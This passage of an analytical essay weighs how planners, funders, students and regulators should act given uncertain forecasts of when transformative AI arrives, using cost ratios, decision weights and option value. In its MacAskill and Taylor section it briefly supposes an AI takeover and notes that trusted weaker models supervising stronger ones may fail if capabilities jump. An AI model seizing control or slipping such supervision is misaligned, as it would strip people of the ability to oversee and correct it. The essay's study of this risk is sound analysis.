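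The correction also depends on whether the error is treated as a fixed number of years or as a proportion of the wait. Suppose milestones that a panel expected in six years arrived in three. Subtracting three years from a 2050 forecast made in 2026 gives 2047, while halving the 24-year wait gives 2038. Both corrections fit the past equally well, and there is little basis for choosing between them until some longer forecasts resolve.

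Showing forecasters their own record and asking for new forecasts is usually better than adjusting the old ones, because the forecasters know which lessons they have already taken into account and the analyst doesn't. An analyst who adjusts the forecasts anyway by adding a constant should publish the uncorrected pool beside the corrected one, so that readers with a different view of the record can undo the correction.

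A bias correction is the same for every reader, unlike a shift for unequal costs, and it would move the date later if past forecasts had been too early. The shift for costs would still be needed if the forecast had no bias. The bias correction comes before the shift for costs. For example, moving LEAP's whole conditional distribution two years earlier changes its 25th percentile from 2039 to 2037, which becomes the planning date for someone with a cost ratio of 3.

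### Questions that would settle it

The next useful evidence will come at the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue, AI's effect on programmers' speed and public opinion, and LEAP has questions for the same date. Because the date is fixed, forecasts that were too fast will count as much as those that were too slow. Most of these forecasters knew about the misses of 2025, so if their benchmark forecasts are too low again, they have not fully corrected for those misses.

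Other tournament questions resolve in 2030, and several concern society instead of test scores. These include labor force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk, which the shorter-term questions couldn't show.

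An analyst could set up a fair test now by asking the panel for median forecasts, for a fixed date, in six areas that depend on AI in different ways, such as mathematics, robotics, company revenue, office employment, medical use and public opinion. If the forecasts are unbiased and the areas are independent, all six results will fall on the same side of the medians only about 3% of the time. If all six areas progress faster than forecast, that would be a good reason to correct AGI forecasts as well. If only mathematics and revenue do, the analyst should correct forecasts in those two areas but not the AGI date.

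## Whether it costs more to plan too late or too early

After pooling the forecasts and correcting them for bias, a planner still needs a cost ratio to choose a date. With LEAP's figures, the planning date is about 2042 if planning too late costs three times as much as planning too early, and 2057 if the two cost the same. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI.

### What each error costs

If AI arrives sooner than planned for, safeguards may not be ready when people need them. Companies may not have secured their models, governments may have no staff who can test them, and a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate will be too late if AI arrives in three. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, and that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risks in time.

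Planning for too early a date can waste money and damage careers. A foundation may fund hurried projects because better ones don't exist yet, and a student may give up training that would have made decades of work more useful. Rules written before anyone understands the danger may also address the wrong problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but it still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe.

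A planner can estimate the cost ratio by working out what each error would cost for a single safeguard. Suppose a government testing team costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of damage in each year that dangerous systems exist. Starting a year too early wastes $20 million. Starting a year too late saves $20 million but allows $100 million of damage, a net loss of $80 million. Being late therefore costs four times as much as being early, so the team should start at the 20th percentile of the pooled forecast for when dangerous systems will arrive.

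Suppose the team's work also delays products, which costs companies $40 million a year. Starting a year too early then costs $60 million, and starting a year too late costs a net $40 million. The ratio of late to early costs falls to two-thirds, and the best starting date moves to the 60th percentile.

Lost credibility is harder to quantify. Toby Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that audiences may dismiss anyone who names a single year once that year passes without incident. He expected some of this in 2027, because many people took the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

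For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before 2029, and a safety group announces that it will. If the group is right, its warning raises the chance of good preparation by 50 percentage points. If it is wrong, officials trust it less, and the chance of good preparation later falls by 20 points. The warning's expected gain is 10 points and its expected loss is 16. If the group instead says that the chance is 20%, the later chance of good preparation might fall by only 5 points if AI doesn't arrive before 2029, so the expected loss is 4 points. This warning is worthwhile if it raises the chance of good preparation for early AI by more than 20 points.

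### The case for extra weight on early arrival

The main argument for favoring early dates is that effort achieves more if AI comes soon. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that fewer people will have had the chance to work on the problem by then, so each contributes more. They can also plan more precisely, because they have a better idea of how companies will build AGI and which governments will matter.

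Early arrival may also account for most of the danger. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, a 30% chance of arriving from 2029 to 2036 and a 50% chance of arriving after 2036, and the risks of catastrophe in those cases are 20%, 5% and 1%. The total risk is 6%, and arrival before 2029 contributes 4 percentage points. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would then have good reason to concentrate on early arrival, even though it will probably not happen. Delaney notes that people who think catastrophe very likely might instead concentrate on late arrival, because it may be their best hope.

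Work done for early arrival often keeps its value if AI comes later. Researchers who learn to test today's models can test later ones too, and a planner who turns out to have more time can change plans. If AI comes early, though, the years spent on a slow project are lost. This argument has limits, because building a movement or negotiating some kinds of treaty can't be rushed at the end.

Delaney is unsure how the considerations balance but leans toward early dates, and suggests acting on the 30th percentile. Under the percentile rule, this implies that planning too late costs about 2.3 times as much as planning too early. With LEAP's figures, it means planning for the mid-2040s.

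### MacAskill and Taylor's reply

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenged the argument that work does more good if timelines are short. They compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, asking how much good a given effort would do in each, regardless of how likely that world is.

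Their answer depends on the kind of work. They value work against an AI takeover as:

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

They value work that improves the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, as:

improvement in that value × probability of avoiding a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor think a takeover is probably more likely if AI comes early. People would have had less time and money to study the problem, and AI would probably improve faster once it automated research. Many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities jump. But today's models learn from human text, which may make them safer than whatever replaces them.

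The higher risk in 2027 gives safety researchers more to reduce, but the value of preventing a takeover also depends on what would happen otherwise. To estimate this, the two writers each multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding a takeover and the failures in the rows above it. These are Taylor's:

| Condition for a near-best future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
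| No other major catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| No serious failure to reflect or to reconcile values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The note gives the last product as 0.14, but the four numbers above it multiply to 0.16. MacAskill's products were much lower, at about 4%, 7% and 4%, but were also highest for 2035. In both sets of estimates, 2027 scores lower than 2035 mainly because a small group could more easily seize power, and 2045 scores lower mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence.

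On these numbers, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on the 2027 world only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this.

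They doubt that it holds for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. With more time, funders could build up organizations and perhaps hire large numbers of AI researchers. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. For people improving the future in other ways, the note tentatively recommends focusing on later dates such as 2045, when those improvements are less likely to be lost to a takeover.

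The estimates are too fragile to establish how much worse one error is than the other. MacAskill and Taylor say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have made 2027 look best. But their framework reveals a gap in the case for early arrival, because a larger reduction in risk can still do less good if the future it protects is worse.

### Ord's broad timelines and the objections

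Ord thinks most people should use a broad probability distribution instead of choosing between short and long timelines, since informed experts still disagree. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He is forecasting the arrival of AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

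He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have started betting on early arrival instead of hedging. By 2035 other companies could lead the field, China could make its own advanced chips, and public opinion about AI could be very different. Plans tailored to today's companies and politicians would then lose much of their value.

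Ord also thinks people give up too easily on slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he conceded that a five-year project might lose up to half its value. It would still be the better choice if, before that loss, it would do more than twice as much good as the alternative.

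One reader accepted the broad distribution but still thought most people should focus on AI arriving early, because effort achieves more in that case and the work would still be useful if AI arrived later. Another doubted that the safety community is hedging properly, since much of its research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be years to use the results, and few people work on slowing AI down.

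Ord's definition also drew criticism because people could argue for years about whether an AI could take over the world. He replied that with a more precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, planners would have to work out how it relates to the deadline they care about. That is a fair defense of the definition for planning, but the definition also makes his forecast harder to score.

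A broader forecast doesn't answer the objection about where effort achieves most, because it covers only when AI will arrive.

### Weighting each period by the effect of effort

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, an essay by Trevor Levin in the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, turns this disagreement into a calculation. In its simplest form, the planner multiplies the probability that AI arrives in each period by how much a unit of effort achieves if it does, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

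weight of a period = (probability × effect of effort) / sum of these products over all periods

Levin uses multipliers of 3 for before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036 and one-third for later. With the probabilities from the earlier example, they give these weights:

| Period | Probability | Multiplier | Product | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 20% | 3 | 0.60 | 56% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 28% |
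| After 2036 | 50% | 1/3 | 0.17 | 16% |

The decision weights are not probabilities. Arrival before 2029 has a weight of 56% but still only a 20% probability, so anyone who bet as if the chance were 56% should expect to lose money. Protection that costs 30% of the loss it would avert isn't worth buying at a probability of 20%, but a planner who mistook the weight for a probability would buy it. Applying a cost ratio to the weights could also count the urgency of early arrival twice.

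The weights are more useful for dividing a budget. If each doubling of the effort devoted to a period adds a fixed benefit proportional to that period's effect of effort, the best plan gives each period a share of the budget equal to its weight. About 56% would then go to preparing for arrival before 2029. If returns to effort never diminished, the whole budget should go to the period with the highest weight.

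Levin warns that the multipliers could be totally wrong, since they come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. The choice of multipliers can matter as much as the forecast. Milder multipliers of 1.5, 1 and two-thirds would give weights of 32%, 32% and 36%. Someone whose work helps most if AI comes late might reverse Levin's multipliers to one-third, 1 and 3, which would give 4%, 16% and 80%.

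### A student, a funder and a regulator

Levin gives the example of a student deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40% more effective, but only until the end of 2036. If only work done before a deadline at the end of 2033 mattered, skipping the degree would give seven years of work. Taking it would give five years of work, each worth 1.4 years without the degree, which also comes to seven.

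A deadline is too simple, though, because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it arrives. Levin applies the multipliers to each period's share of those decisions instead of to the probability of arrival. The shares, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, are 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later.

Based on the shares alone, the student's work up to 2036 scores 60 without the degree (15 + 25 + 20) and 63 with it (1.4 × 45), so the degree is slightly better. With the multipliers and rescaling, the scores are 87 without it and 61 with it. Even a multiplier well below 3 would change the answer, since the degree is the worse choice whenever effort before 2029 achieves more than 1.2 times as much as effort from 2029 to 2036.

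A research funder can save money for later, which a student can't do with time. Suppose invested money doubles by 2035, but there is a one-third chance that AI arrives first and makes it useless. A saved dollar is then worth $1.33 on average. Spending it now is better only if a dollar achieves at least a third more today than in 2035.

Some early grants may pass that test easily. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes the AI safety group Timaeus, which raised about $600,000 in 2023. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Crediting Timaeus with a fifth of that grant gives a 53-fold return. But this example was picked in hindsight for its success, and attracting a later grant doesn't show that a group reduced any risk.

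Acting too early costs less if a regulator can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. Suppose a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents costs $5 million a year and would avert $100 million of damage if AI arrives within three years. If officials review the rule after three years and repeal it if it isn't useful, a false alarm costs $15 million. Ignoring any later benefits, the rule is worth adopting if the chance of arrival within three years is above about 15%. If a useless rule would stay in force for twelve years, a false alarm would cost $60 million, and the chance would have to be above about 41%.

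In the July interview, Ord compares a government to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for a decade. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. He recommends that individuals specialize while the wider community covers every plausible date.

### Reversibility and the option to wait

*Metis AI* (2026) summarizes two of the main ideas from economists' work on decisions that are hard to undo. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the freedom to choose differently later has a value of its own. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared making an irreversible investment to exercising a financial option, so someone who can wait should demand more than a positive expected return before committing.

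Suppose AI has a 50% chance of coming early, and a safeguard that costs 40 is worth 100 if it does and nothing otherwise. Waiting a year would reveal whether AI is coming early but would reduce the safeguard's value to 80. A pilot costing 5 would keep that value at 95 despite the delay.

| Choice | Net value if AI comes early | Net value if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now, with no refund | 60 | −40 | 10 |
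| Commit now, with 30 refundable if AI doesn't come early | 60 | −10 | 25 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Run a pilot, then decide | 50 | −5 | 22.5 |

Committing with no refund is better than doing nothing, but waiting is twice as good as committing, and a pilot is better still. If the planner could recover most of the cost, committing now would be best. For a similar reason, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends pilots to companies adopting AI. A company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own work.

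Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a year's delay reduced the safeguard's value to 50 instead of 80, waiting would be worth only 5 on average, and committing with no refund would be better. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favor early action.

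People are learning slowly about when AI will arrive, and Ord thinks the uncertainty probably won't clear up until the events are happening. Meanwhile, forecasts can move in either direction. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that timelines shortened in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then became longer than before in the second half of the year. A student who dropped out in the spring because of the shorter forecasts might have regretted it by winter. Quick responses to new forecasts make most sense when they are easy to reverse.

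Researchers may learn faster about which safeguards work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to insert a fixed period of extra safety research into AI development. The danger at any moment is:

hazard = *h*(*F*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is how capable AI is, *h*(*F*) is the hazard without any safety knowledge, and *S* is the amount of that knowledge. Increasing *S* by 0.7 roughly halves the hazard. Early research protects people for more of AI's development, but stronger models might make later research more productive, and knowledge about today's models might lose value as AI changes. In the paper's main scenario, neither happens, so doing the research first is best. If either does, waiting is better only if its benefits outweigh both the protection lost and the hazard during the delay.

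A slowdown can also keep options open. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), restraint today lets society halt a technology later if it proves too dangerous. But people also learn by developing the technology, so a slowdown delays some of that learning. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because people had since learned a great deal from stronger systems without significant harm. That is some evidence that the pause wasn't needed, but it doesn't show that pausing would have been a bad decision given what people knew in 2023.

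### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Funders could test the claim that work for early arrival keeps its value. They could look at grants from 2022 to 2024 that planned for AI arriving within a few years and check how much of the work people still use. They could also count how many slow projects funded in those years produced anything useful sooner than planned. If most of the short-term work is already obsolete, the case for favoring early dates is much weaker.

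It would also help to analyze where effort goes now, as Delaney suggests. If most safety researchers already prepare for arrival before 2029, one more may achieve less by joining them than a multiplier of 3 implies. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a table with specific actions in the rows, arrival periods in the columns and a rough estimate of impact in each cell. Several people could fill it in separately before comparing answers.

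Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much worse a future led by an authoritarian government would be, and these tests can't resolve that part. The harm from false alarms is easier to study. Researchers could ask officials now how much they trust AI forecasters, and ask the same officials again in 2028. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then and trust has barely changed, warning too early does less harm than Ord fears.
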